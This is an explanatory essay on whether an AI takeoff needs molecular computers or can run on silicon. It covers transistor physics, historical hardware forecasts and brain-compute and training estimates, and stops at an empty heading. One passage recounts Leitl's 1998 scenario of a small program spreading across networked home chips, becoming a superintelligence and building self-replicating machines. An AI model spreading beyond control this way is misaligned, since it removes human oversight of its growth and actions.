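# Does an AI takeoff need molecular computers, or is silicon enough?

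## What does it mean to say that silicon is enough?

Nearly all computers and AI systems today run on silicon chips. An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Since the 1990s, forecasters have disagreed about what hardware a takeoff would need. Many early forecasters expected silicon to stop improving before it could support one, and looked to molecular computers, whose working parts are single molecules. Others thought conventional chips would be enough if they were used in greater numbers and arranged better.

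Whether silicon is enough depends on how much computing a takeoff requires, and how soon. Silicon could be enough without being the best option. The IBM physicist Alan Fowler wrote in 1997, in *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory*, that any successor to silicon must match it in most properties and clearly beat it in at least one. That is a test of what engineers will adopt, and a molecular device might one day pass it even if a takeoff doesn't need the device.

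### How a silicon chip computes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The standard kind is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). It has two terminals in a piece of silicon, the source and the drain, separated by a short region called the channel. A thin insulating layer covers the channel, and a third terminal, the gate, sits on top of it. In an n-type MOSFET, the manufacturer adds impurities that give the source and drain many mobile electrons but leave the channel with almost none, so very little current can cross. A positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons towards the silicon surface beneath it. When the gate voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, these electrons form a conducting path and the switch is on. Removing the voltage removes the path and turns the switch off. Fowler credits silicon's long dominance more to its natural oxide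 than to silicon itself, because the oxide is stable, insulates extremely well and keeps out most contaminants.

A p-type MOSFET instead conducts when its gate voltage is low. CMOS (complementary MOS), the circuit technology of nearly all processors, pairs the two types. The simplest CMOS circuit turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Its p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, its n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and both gates share one input. A high input turns the n-type transistor on and the p-type off, which pulls the output low. A low input has the opposite effect. Larger arrangements of these pairs perform every other logical operation.

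In either state one transistor of the pair is off, so no current runs steadily from supply to ground. The circuit draws appreciable power only while its output is changing, whereas older circuits drew power even while holding a value. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a circuit is switching only around 1 percent of the time even in a very active machine, and the move to CMOS in the 1980s cut the power used per computation by a factor of more than 30.

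### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

People often confuse two regularities about shrinking transistors. The first, Moore's law, is about the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The law is an observation about an industry and does not cover speed or heat.

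Dennard scaling is a piece of device physics. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) used a commercial transistor with a channel about 5 micrometres long to design one with a 1-micrometre channel. They divided every length and voltage by five and multiplied the impurity concentration by five. When they built both transistors and plotted the small one's currents and voltages on axes reduced by the same factor, the two sets of curves nearly matched.

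For a general shrinking factor κ, the rule has these consequences. A given area holds κ² times as many transistors. Each switches κ times faster. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance (the charge that the circuit must move per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls by κ³. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out the resulting sum for heat:

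power per unit area = (circuits per unit area) × (capacitance) × (clock rate) × (voltage)²

= κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

With κ at its typical value of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors as the last, ran 1.4 times faster and gave off no more heat per square millimetre.

If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the final 1/κ² drops out of the calculation and the heat per unit area doubles with every generation. Moore's law can then continue while Dennard scaling fails, which is roughly what happened from the mid-2000s. Voltages could no longer fall in step with size, so designers stopped relying on faster clocks and put several processors on each chip instead. Dennard and colleagues had already found in 1974 that the current leaking through a transistor just below its threshold does not scale with the rest. "The end of Moore's law" is therefore ambiguous.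 Silicon did reach a limit on heat and clock speed around 2005, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing.

### Why a "2-nanometre" process has no part of that size

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, and the current names suggest that the features on silicon chips are almost as small as atoms allow. One nanometre is barely the width of five silicon atoms. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025.

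Until the mid-1990s, the number in a generation's name matched both the length of the transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal wire to the next, according to the technology journalist Samuel Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense*. Each generation made these features 30 percent smaller, which halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and so doubled the number that fit in the same space. Then manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, so the 130-nanometre generation had 70-nanometre gates. Later the gates almost stopped shrinking, but the numbers in the names kept falling. Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 had gates 26 nanometres long, and IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives 15 nanometres for the gates of the 7-nanometre generation. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, told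 Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

In TSMC's 2-nanometre process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires about 26. Even the experimental silicon transistors that Intel's researchers described in 2024 had gates 6 nanometres long, according to Semiconductor Digest. The "2-nanometre" label instead indicates an improvement on the previous generation. TSMC reported that its densest 2-nanometre circuits run 14 to 15 percent faster than their 3-nanometre predecessors at equal power, or save 24 to 35 percent of the power, depending on the voltage.

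So the names are poor evidence that silicon is nearly finished, but they aren't evidence that it can keep improving indefinitely either. Gargini expected that printing smaller features would reach its limit around 2029, and that further gains in density would then have to come from stacking transistors in layers.

### What counts as molecular computing

"Molecular computing" means computing with machines whose working parts are individual molecules or atomically precise structures. These machines otherwise have very little in common.

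Molecular electronics still uses electric current, but its components are single molecules or small groups of them. Each component sits between two electrodes and acts as a wire, a switch or a memory cell. Switches this small work differently. The gate of a MOSFET controls how many electrons fill a channel, whereas the gate of a single-molecule transistor shifts the molecule's energy levels, which determines whether a single electron can hop on and off.

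A mechanical nanocomputer would do its logic with moving parts of molecular size instead of electric current. For example, designers have proposed a rod a few atoms thick that represents a 1 or a 0 by its position and either blocks another rod or lets it slide past.

DNA computing takes place in liquid. Chemists design strands of DNA so that an input strand binds to a matching strand and pushes a third strand free, which can trigger the next reaction. Enormous numbers of strands react at once, but each step can't happen until the molecules drift into contact.

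Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others. A test tube of DNA that carries out a logical operation has no bearing on whether anyone can wire up a billion single-molecule transistors, and an argument about the energy use of sliding rods does not apply to DNA.

Some devices are borderline cases. A carbon nanotube is a rolled sheet of carbon one atom thick, and one can reasonably call it a molecule. But engineers can use it in place of the silicon channel between the source and drain of an otherwise ordinary transistor. They can do the same with "two-dimensional" semiconductors, which are crystals only a few atoms thick. Intel (2023) announced n-type and p-type prototypes of this kind of transistor, including a p-type device made on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size that advanced chip factories use for silicon.

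These devices use the materials of molecular electronics but operate as MOSFETs, with a gate that raises and lowers a barrier to a stream of electrons, and n-type and p-type versions that work in pairs. Their operation matters more than their material for the question of takeoff. The National Research Council pointed out in 2011 that many proposed replacements for CMOS transistors also regulate the flow of electrons over a barrier and will therefore meet power limits of their own. A nanotube channel may well improve a chip, but the chip is still subject to the physics that constrains silicon. Such transistors may also end up on the same chip as silicon ones, since manufacturers can build them at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the layers underneath. It makes more sense to count them as an extension of the conventional route than as the molecular computers of the early forecasts,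 although a forecaster who predicted only that another material would replace silicon in the channel could fairly claim them as a success.

### Enough for what?

A takeoff involves at least three thresholds, and each asks something different of the hardware.

One goal is to reach human-level AI, meaning systems that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, including AI research. This takes some fixed amount of computing, though the amount is uncertain. If enough existing chips can supply it, silicon is enough, regardless of how much further transistors can improve.

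If AI systems are to keep improving quickly during a takeoff, and that improvement depends on more computing, the supply of computing has to keep growing for as long as the takeoff lasts. How long silicon can support that growth depends partly on how much more energy-efficient chips can become. Researchers measure this efficiency in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that CMOS can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in FP4, a coarse 4-bit number format. They aimed only to be right within a factor of ten. Their estimate is roughly two hundred times the efficiency of chips at the time, which leaves between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would reach the limit in about fifteen years. If a takeoff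 required computing to double every six months, and all of that growth had to come from efficiency, it would reach the limit in under four years.

The remaining threshold is getting close to the ultimate limits of computing, the most computation that physics allows with a given amount of energy. One marker is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate, a single FP4 operation would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some seventy thousand times as much. Part of the gap arises because one such operation erases more than one bit. But a computer that avoided erasing bits would not be bound by the Landauer limit on each operation, so the ultimate limits are even further away, and conventional CMOS will not get near them.

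Silicon could therefore be enough for human-level AI and still fall far short of the ultimate limits, whether or not it is enough for a long takeoff. If AI reaches human level on silicon, AI systems could then help design molecular computers, which would make those computers a product of the takeoff rather than a condition for it.

### Two identities

Two simple equations connect transistors to the total amount of computing. Both are true by definition. The first is:

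computing rate = power × energy efficiency

Multiplying power, in joules per second, by efficiency, in operations per joule, gives operations per second. Dividing Ho and colleagues' ceiling by two hundred gives an efficiency of about 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule for a 2023 chip. If we ignore cooling and idle time, a data centre that supplies such chips with 100 megawatts, or 10⁸ joules per second, performs about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. Ten such data centres perform about 2.3 × 10²² operations per second without any improvement in the transistors.

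The second identity concerns a budget:

computing bought = money × operations per dollar

A hypothetical chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for four years, about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, at a total cost of $40,000 including electricity. It delivers 1.26 × 10²³ operations, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, so a billion dollars buys 3.2 × 10²⁷. If the budget rises to ten billion dollars and the total cost per chip falls to $20,000, perhaps because the factory has paid off its equipment, the buyer gets twenty times as much computing without any change to the transistors.

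Neither equation shows whether anyone can find the extra power or money. Needing more power also means needing more money, because every additional chip needs electricity and cooling. The National Research Council warned that if the energy per operation falls more slowly than performance rises, the cost of supplying power and removing heat will come to dominate the cost of the hardware. It judged in 2011 that power already limited the performance per dollar of many computers.

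## Why did forecasters expect molecules to replace silicon?

Forecasters expected that silicon transistors would stop shrinking within a decade or two and that computers built from molecules would then take over. This expectation extended beyond futurists. Technology Review's *A Collection of Articles* (2000), the first special issue that MIT's magazine published that year, was about what would happen once silicon neared its limits. But some of the best-known forecasters thought that human-level AI would arrive without molecular computers.

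### Deadlines for silicon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought that "present silicon technology" would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He trusted Moore's law for forecasts up to about 2012. For later dates, he argued, forecasters would have to work out what physics permits, from which they could learn what engineers could build but not when.

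Others extrapolated the shrinking of components to a physical limit. The computer scientist Hal Finney (2002) posted *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for early enthusiasts of superhuman AI. He assumed that gates would be 45 nanometres long in 2003 and that each generation, lasting about two years, would divide that length by 1.4. Gates would then reach 10 nanometres in about 2012, and he thought that conventional transistors would not work at that length. Another member, scerir (2002), replied with a passage from the physicists Adami and Dowling, who had extrapolated from Moore's law that the average number of elementary objects taking part in one computation would fall to about one around 2012. A computer that relies on single electrons or atoms has to cope with quantum uncertainty.

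The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 because transistor features would then be only a few atoms wide. Gordon Moore himself pushed back his estimate of when the law would end. In 1997 he expected it to last another 10 to 12 years, according to a correspondent whom the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) quoted on the Extropians list. In April 2005 he expected another 10 to 20 years, according to a news story that the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2005) circulated under the title *Moore says his law won't last*.

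*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), describes similar warnings from the mid-1970s. The finest details on a chip were then approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and experienced engineers wrote that miniaturisation would soon end. They warned that random variation in the few impurity atoms defining each component would soon spoil most components, that wires would interfere with their neighbours, and that chips would give off more heat than anyone could remove. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, placed the impurities more precisely, lowered the voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Moravec says most of these remedies had existed in research laboratories for years before the industry needed them and paid to develop them.

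Moravec read a new round of alarms in 1996 the same way. Some were about money, since a new factory was about to cost a billion dollars. He answered that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers at a higher price, so the huge factories were a sign of fierce competition. But Ken Huck (2002) saw the rising cost as a threat in his Extropians list post *What driving --Moore's Law to hit the wall in 10 years*. He argued that if each generation needs costlier factories and companies build fewer of them, poor returns on capital could slow the shrinking of transistors before physics does.

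The false alarms are a good reason to distrust any particular date for the end of shrinking, but a weaker reason to think that shrinking can continue, because engineers in the 1970s had much more room to shrink. A 3-micrometre feature is roughly 15,000 silicon atoms across, while Finney's 10-nanometre gate is roughly 50.

### What molecules seemed to offer

The most obvious attraction was size. Kwok and Ellenbogen, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the MITRE Corporation, described single molecules that acted as switches and wires a million times smaller than those on silicon chips. Moravec thought such switches might fit a billion times more circuitry in a given volume. The factor is so large partly because it compares volumes rather than areas. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson pointed out in *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics* (2004) that a conventional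 chip is a thin film of circuitry on a thick slab that does no computing.

Jurvetson also observed that one drop of water contains more molecules than all the transistors ever built. A drop of 0.05 millilitres contains about 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules, but none of them is a switch, and nobody can send a signal to a chosen one. Robert Bradbury (2002) told the Extropians list that a company called CALMEC already stored data by flipping molecules between left-handed and right-handed forms. He said it still had to use a large number of molecules to write and read a signal, apparently because its lasers could not target anything smaller.

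Jurvetson's second argument was about power. He wrote that engineers could not stack transistors into solid blocks because the silicon would melt, whereas the brain packs its cells into three dimensions and is about 100 million times more energy-efficient than a microprocessor. He quoted Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard, who thought it physically possible to do the work of all the world's computers on one watt. As a rough check, the Landauer limit allows one watt to erase about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits per second at room temperature. For a billion computers that each perform three billion operations per second, that is a little over a hundred erased bits per operation. Williams may well have been right about the physics, but his computer would have to run close to the Landauer limit, and the small size of molecular switches is not evidence that it could.

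Another reason was the expected cost of manufacture. Finney had called it "a crazy long shot" to get any replacement for silicon into mass production within ten years, because the industry would have to convert so many factories. Eugen Leitl (2002) replied that molecular circuits would assemble themselves and so would not need those factories. He said chemists could synthesise the parts cheaply and coat an existing silicon chip with them. He expected molecular memories by 2012, molecular logic soon afterwards, and "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible, at least a decade after that. Gregory Sullivan had earlier suggested a mixed method, in which larger printed structures would guide the molecules into place. Cheap parts would answer only part of Finney's objection, since he had also asked about quality, consistency, yield and testing. Even if chemists could make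 a billion molecular switches at once, they would still have to find out which ones worked.

In the same discussion, John Clark (2002) shared a *New York Times* report that IBM had built carbon nanotube transistors that carried two to four times as much current as comparable silicon ones. Phaedon Avouris, who managed the research, said that commercial chips might be as much as ten years away and that hybrids of silicon and nanotubes would come first. The transistors were MOSFETs with a nanotube channel, so they extended the conventional approach.

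Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines ran first on electromechanical parts, then on relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, and the growth continued through every change. He called each technology a paradigm and held that each follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off by the time the next paradigm has taken over. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, integrated circuits, and he expected the sixth to use the third dimension.

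In 2001 Kurzweil's candidates for what would follow Moore's law included nanotubes and DNA, but also three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing and quantum computing. A year or two later he spoke specifically of three-dimensional molecular computing, and said that everyone now believed it was feasible and that it would arrive well before Moore's law ran out. In 2007 he told an audience that a nanotube circuit would reach the market the following year.

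Four successful transitions are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but hardly any evidence about which technology will come next. Transistors already had a market in portable radios when they displaced vacuum tubes in computers, and molecular switches had nothing comparable. Building chips in three dimensions is also a separate idea from building them with molecules. Engineers can stack layers of silicon, and the molecular film that Leitl wanted to lay on a chip would have been nearly flat.

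### Nanotechnology first, or AI first?

Molecular computers also entered the forecasts through molecular nanotechnology. In its most ambitious form, this means a general assembler, a machine that could build almost any stable structure by placing its atoms or molecules. Such a machine could build molecular computers. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, used this possibility in what he called the nanotech-uploading argument, to show that explosive progress would come even if nobody ever worked out how to write the software for a superhuman mind.

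The argument starts by assuming that someone builds a general assembler in the first half of the twenty-first century. The assembler makes it possible to build very fast computers and to upload people, which means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Bostrom cited a design by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, for a mechanical nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. An upload that ran a million times faster than a person would live through more than two thousand years in a day. Within 24 hours, the uploads would design better computers, perhaps electronic or quantum ones, build them with their own molecular laboratory, move onto them and repeat the process.

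Bostrom wrote that the singularity might happen before uploading and that his argument showed only that it would happen "no later". The argument therefore sets a latest date for a takeoff, assuming the assembler is built, and leaves open whether silicon could produce superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrives. In his longer essay of the same period, Bostrom gave molecular nanotechnology one line in a footnote, as something to consider "in the longer term".

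Its last step is the most doubtful. To a mind running a million times faster, an hour-long experiment seems to last 114 years. The uploads could not finish the work in a day unless their experiments were fast too, which is why Bostrom gave them a laboratory that works at molecular speeds. Uploading also still requires some understanding of the mind, because somebody has to know which details of a brain a scan must record, and be able to record them.

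Leitl (1998) had put the events in the reverse order two months earlier. He imagined powerful reconfigurable chips in every cellar, joined by fast networks. A small program could spread across them, become a superintelligence, and then work out how to make a self-replicating molecular machine, perhaps in a few days. After that, he wrote, it would have "basically optimal hardware". In his scenario, ordinary electronics are enough to reach superhuman AI, and molecular machines are needed only for the growth afterwards.

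### The case for more of the same

In 1997 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to make computers something like a quadrillion times faster in a few leaps, far more than a singularity could need. By May 2002 he had come to think that nothing so exotic was necessary. Replying to Finney's warning, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that if Moore's law stayed on track until 2012, "that should be more than enough". If it did not, and no new technology appeared, he expected the industry to put more processors on each chip, make chips three-dimensional and put more chips in each machine. He thought these steps would sustain progress until 2030, and he would be very surprised if anyone needed more.

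In a few lines and without figures, he identified the weak point of the molecular forecasts. Finney's calculation was about the length of a gate, but more chips can increase the total amount of computing even if gates stop shrinking. Suppose shrinking had ended in 2012 and computing had to keep doubling every two years until 2030. Those nine doublings would multiply computing by 512, which could be achieved with eight times as many processors per chip, eight layers and eight times as many chips. If computing had to double every 18 months, the factor would be 4,096, and each of the three numbers would have to be 16.

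The plan works only if the task divides into parts that many processors can handle at once. Bostrom had argued that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so a great number of moderately fast processors would be enough. In a 2000 postscript, he gave the example of IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer, which would get its power from massive parallelism instead of much faster processors, and proposed measuring progress by how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. His list of ways past the 2007 limit was almost entirely conventional engineering, including extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer patterns, additional layers, larger wafers and faster semiconductors such as gallium arsenide.

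Moravec was interested in single-molecule switches and wrote that molecular and quantum computers would matter "sooner or later", but he too thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without them. Members of the Extropians list were also hopeful about silicon. When Intel announced a transistor that leaked less current and used a new insulating material, Robert Bradbury called it "signs of the singularity type news" in a post that Brian Atkins quoted.

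Under this plan, extra computing takes more money and power, whereas shrinking used to provide it almost free. Bostrom noted in 1997 that a machine twice as fast as the fastest existing supercomputer cost $94 million, so even huge budgets would buy only a modest gain in the short term. Stacking chips also makes heat harder to remove, as Jurvetson said. Mike Lorrey (2002) answered Yudkowsky by proposing different materials instead. He wrote that the 2012 limit applied only to silicon and copper, that gallium arsenide and gold would give another boost, and that a switch to chips that compute with light would begin around 2005.

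### How the forecasts have fared

Shrinking did slow, though not equally by every measure. Heat became a barrier in about 2004, but transistor counts were still doubling every two years, as Johnston noted in *Could the molecules of life supplant Moore's law?* (2012). A post that Leitl answered in January 2002 said Intel's research was expected to lead to chips with a billion transistors running at 20 gigahertz, when its best chip had 42 million running at 1.7 gigahertz. Chipmakers have since gone far beyond a billion transistors, but no ordinary processor has come near 20 gigahertz.

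The shrinking of gates slowed next. On Finney's trend, gates would have been 10 nanometres long by 2012, but even the later 7-nanometre generation had gates about 15 nanometres long.

Computing as a whole kept growing. By Bostrom's figure, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. El Capitan, a supercomputer that runs on silicon CMOS chips, reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in late 2024. Top speed therefore doubled roughly every 16 months for 27 years. Part of the increase came from larger machines that use more processors and more power, so transistors did not necessarily improve at that rate.

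The table grades the forecasts on the two matters separately, as of late 2026.

| Forecast | Silicon's limits | Growth and succession |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: present silicon technology reaches its limit about 2007 | Close for clock speed and heat; wrong if it meant the end of shrinking | Right that other methods would continue the growth |
| Moravec: features below 0.1 micrometres within a decade, then quantum interference components | Right | Wrong about the components; MOSFETs still do the work |
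| Gordon Moore in 1997: 10 to 12 more years | Too short | Transistor counts were still doubling in 2012 |
| Gordon Moore in 2005, via Bellovin: 10 to 20 more years | Reasonable; gates had almost stopped shrinking by the end of that period | Denser chips were still arriving in 2025 |
| Kurzweil: Moore's law ends by 2019, with features a few atoms wide | Right about a slowdown; gates were still about 75 atoms long | No molecular successor |
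| Kurzweil: nanotube circuit on the market in 2008 | No claim | Wrong; nanotubes have not displaced silicon in mainstream chips |
| Finney: 10-nanometre gates by 2012 will need something fundamentally new | Right that the trend in gate length could not continue | Growth continued on redesigned MOSFETs |
| Adami and Dowling, via scerir: about one elementary object per computation around 2012 | Wrong by a wide margin | Growth continued |
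| Leitl: molecular memories by 2012, logic soon after | No claim | Wrong for mainstream computers |
| Avouris, via Clark: nanotube chips for sale within about ten years | No claim | Missed |
| Lorrey: light-based chips in full swing by 2012 | Right that silicon and copper would run into trouble | Wrong; transistors still perform the logic |
| Jurvetson: silicon CMOS as obsolete as the vacuum tube by 2029 | Open, but almost certainly wrong | No successor in sight by that date |
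| Yudkowsky: more processors, layers and chips suffice until 2030 | No date for the end of shrinking | Open; the predicted methods are in use |
| Bostrom: general assembler by 2050 | No claim | Open; nobody has built one |

Jurvetson's forecast still has three years to come true. But TSMC's 2-nanometre silicon process is barely a year old, and chipmakers plan to use factories of that kind for more than four years.

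Kurzweil deserves more credit for predicting three-dimensional chips than for predicting molecular computers. His 2001 list included three-dimensional silicon, and manufacturers now stack memory chips in many layers. His later, more specific prediction failed.

Yudkowsky had already named the methods that the heat barrier of 2004 forced the industry to adopt. The growth in computing since 2012 does not fully test his fallback plan, though, because it came from smaller and more efficient transistors as well as more processors, and his plan did not require better transistors. His first claim, that Moore's law until 2012 would be more than enough for human-level AI, looks worse. Transistor counts stayed on track until then, but human-level AI did not follow. Better software might have produced it on the machines of 2012, but the developers who later made rapid progress used far more computing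 than those machines could supply.

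## How much computing does a takeoff require?

Forecasters in the 1990s used the human brain as their benchmark because it was the only known system with human-level intelligence. They reasoned that a computer that matched the brain's processing power could, with the right software, match its abilities. But neurons don't perform arithmetic operations we can count, so each estimate of the brain's processing power depends on which details of the brain a computer would have to reproduce.

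### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs could already do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and he took each one to signal an edge or some movement in a small patch of the image. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

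10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 10⁵ and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the brain is shaky. He scaled by size, but his counts of neurons, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000 and would give 10¹² instructions per second. As a check, he offered the chess computer Deep Blue, which had narrowly beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its chips were equivalent to a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a third or a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible, so the check does little to narrow the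 estimate.

Bostrom counted the signals that neurons send each other across synapses, the junctions between them:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

Bostrom counted each bit in the brain's signals as one operation, for a total of 10¹⁷ operations per second. He considered this close to an upper bound because it assumes that a computer must simulate every neuron separately. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so much of the activity may be redundant. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, works out to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. That would be enough only if a program could reproduce what a block of a thousand neurons does without simulating each one. Bostrom saw no reason to think the rest of the brain is less redundant than the retina.

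In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would probably be enough. His main calculation resembles Bostrom's, but he assumed that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second instead of 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's own formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so most of the gap between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates comes from the assumed firing rate.

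Carlsmith also re-examined the retina, which does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, for example. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. He gave these higher figures little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need all the computing they use. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

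Silicon chips passed most of these figures some time ago. In 2020 a single V100 graphics chip, which cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither made human-level AI possible at the time, because nobody had the necessary software.

Carlsmith compared his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. A count of operations per second also leaves out memory and the speed at which data can move. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

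### Training takes far more than running

Modern AI systems get their software through training. A neural network contains many adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, works out how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier. Classifying one image takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP, whereas training the network took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

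Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then to copy the results into every robot. A machine that performs 10¹⁷ instructions per second performs about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. Most later estimates of the training requirement are much higher.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her formula is:

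training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing that the model uses per "subjective second", the work it does in place of one second of human thought. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The remaining terms give the number of such stretches that training requires, which rises with the number of parameters, P. K and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Bigger models therefore take more computing to train, both because they use more per subjective second and because they need more experience.

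Her median estimates run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. A model that can learn from feedback on each word needs far less computing than one that must finish a year-long project before anyone can judge it, because a year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. Dividing the lower estimate by F gives 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 30 million years of experience, compared with about 10⁹ seconds for a 30-year-old.

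According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra also treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing can "train" a general intelligence, and asked what should count as the brain's training. One answer is a single childhood. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Another answer is all of evolution since the first neurons, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. Google trained its PaLM language model of 2022 with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and did not get human-level AI, so one childhood's worth was not enough with the methods of the time. The evolutionary figure is probably far too high, since engineers don't have to search as blindly as natural selection did.

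The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier, with 2023 chips, would take about 140 years to perform 10³¹ operations, even in the coarse FP4 format. A hundred such data centres would take about 17 months. For 10³⁸ operations, the hundred data centres would need 14 million years, and still about 70,000 years with chips at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS. At the top of Cotra's range, conventional chips could not supply enough computing for the methods of 2020. The case for a radically better device would then be strong unless the methods improved.

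Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026. She had expected better algorithms to make computing about 1.3 times as effective each year, but data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the figure at about 3. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, where most of the easy gains had already been made, and had said that she spent little time on this part of the forecast. Over six years, improvement at 1.3 times a year cuts the computing requirement by a factor of 5, while 3 times a year cuts it by a factor of about 700. If the faster trend applies to transformative AI, a task that needed 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods needs about 10²⁸ with 2026 methods. Nobody can confirm this until someone has trained such a system.

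The review also argues that the shortest and longest horizons now look unlikely. AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. This evidence is indirect, because how long a person takes to do a task is not the same as how much experience a model needs to learn it. A model might learn to do day-long tasks from feedback on much shorter ones.

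Another weak point is the comparison between brains and artificial systems. In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that Cotra had judged the efficiency of human technology partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which had little to do with how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020.

A developer that trained a human-level AI researcher with 10³¹ FLOP would own the hardware to run a very large research workforce as soon as training ended. If training took about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the developer's chips would have to perform 10²⁴ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each copy, the same chips could then run 100 million copies of the finished system at human speed, if they had enough memory.

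### If faster minds build faster computers

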